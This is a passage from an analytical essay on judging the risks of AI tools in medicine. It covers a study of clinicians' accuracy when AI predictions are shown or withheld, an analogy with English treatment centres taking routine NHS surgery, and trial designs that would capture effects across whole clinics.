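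The results below are for the conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or among the few correct ones chosen for withholding.

| Result | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians did not give | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the increase in unneeded treatment but not the increase in missed treatment. Out of every 100 treatments that patients needed, clinicians missed 11 more than they did without AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent. Alternatively, the predictions still shown may have drawn clinicians' attention to other conditions. Overall accuracy was 55%, against 62% without AI, but that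 difference could be due to chance.

Experience with such tools may help. Among the 181 clinicians who had not used them in their own practice, the rate of missed treatment rose by 13 percentage points when the AI withheld predictions, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups properly.

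The experiment is weaker evidence about complete handovers, because the AI usually withheld only part of its assessment, whereas a doctor who receives a whole case may see no prediction at all. The clinicians also answered an online survey, where a mistake could not hurt anyone. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could account for some of the later errors, but not for the return of unneeded treatment to its earlier level. Still, the result is enough reason to check doctors' old harm rate before using it in the formula for total risk.

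### What treatment centres left to NHS hospitals

England's independent treatment centres took low-risk operations from NHS hospitals, much as an AI takes routine requests from doctors. In the study by Browne and colleagues, hip patients' quality of life after surgery averaged 0.82 at the centres and 0.72 at NHS hospitals. Adjusting for case mix reduced the gap from 0.10 to 0.06.

These figures allow a rough estimate for the whole service. If the adjustment is right, the centres' patients would have averaged about 0.76 with NHS care. Suppose a hospital treats equal numbers of these healthier patients and its present patients, who average 0.72. Its overall average is 0.74. If a centre takes the healthier half, the hospital's average falls to 0.72, although its surgeons are as good as before. The average for all patients rises to 0.77, because the healthier half now averages 0.82.

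That gain depends on the hospital's remaining patients doing as well as they did before. If their average fell by 0.06, the gain would disappear. Comparing the two kinds of provider over the same period cannot show whether it fell, because the comparison doesn't include a score for the same hospital with its routine patients still there.

Losing simple operations may harm hospitals in two ways. The Royal College of Ophthalmologists worried about the training of young surgeons. If trainees get less practice on simple eyes, their patients may have more complications years later, long after outcomes are ordinarily measured. Also, if a hospital is paid the same for a simple operation as for a complex one, losing the simple ones leaves it with less to spend on each patient's care. Neither concern proves that care got worse.

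Most trials of AI would also miss such effects. If a clinic randomly assigns each eligible patient to the AI or to a doctor, the same doctors treat the human group, the patients the AI hands over and ineligible patients. Any loss of skill or attention could then harm patients in both groups without changing the difference in outcomes between them. The doctors would also still get half of the routine requests, so their work would change less than if the AI handled all of them.

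Evaluators could avoid both problems by randomly assigning whole clinics to introduce the AI or wait, and counting harm among all patients who ask for a renewal, eligible or not. Such a trial would need many clinics, because their patients and staff differ, and would have to run for years to detect a decline in training.
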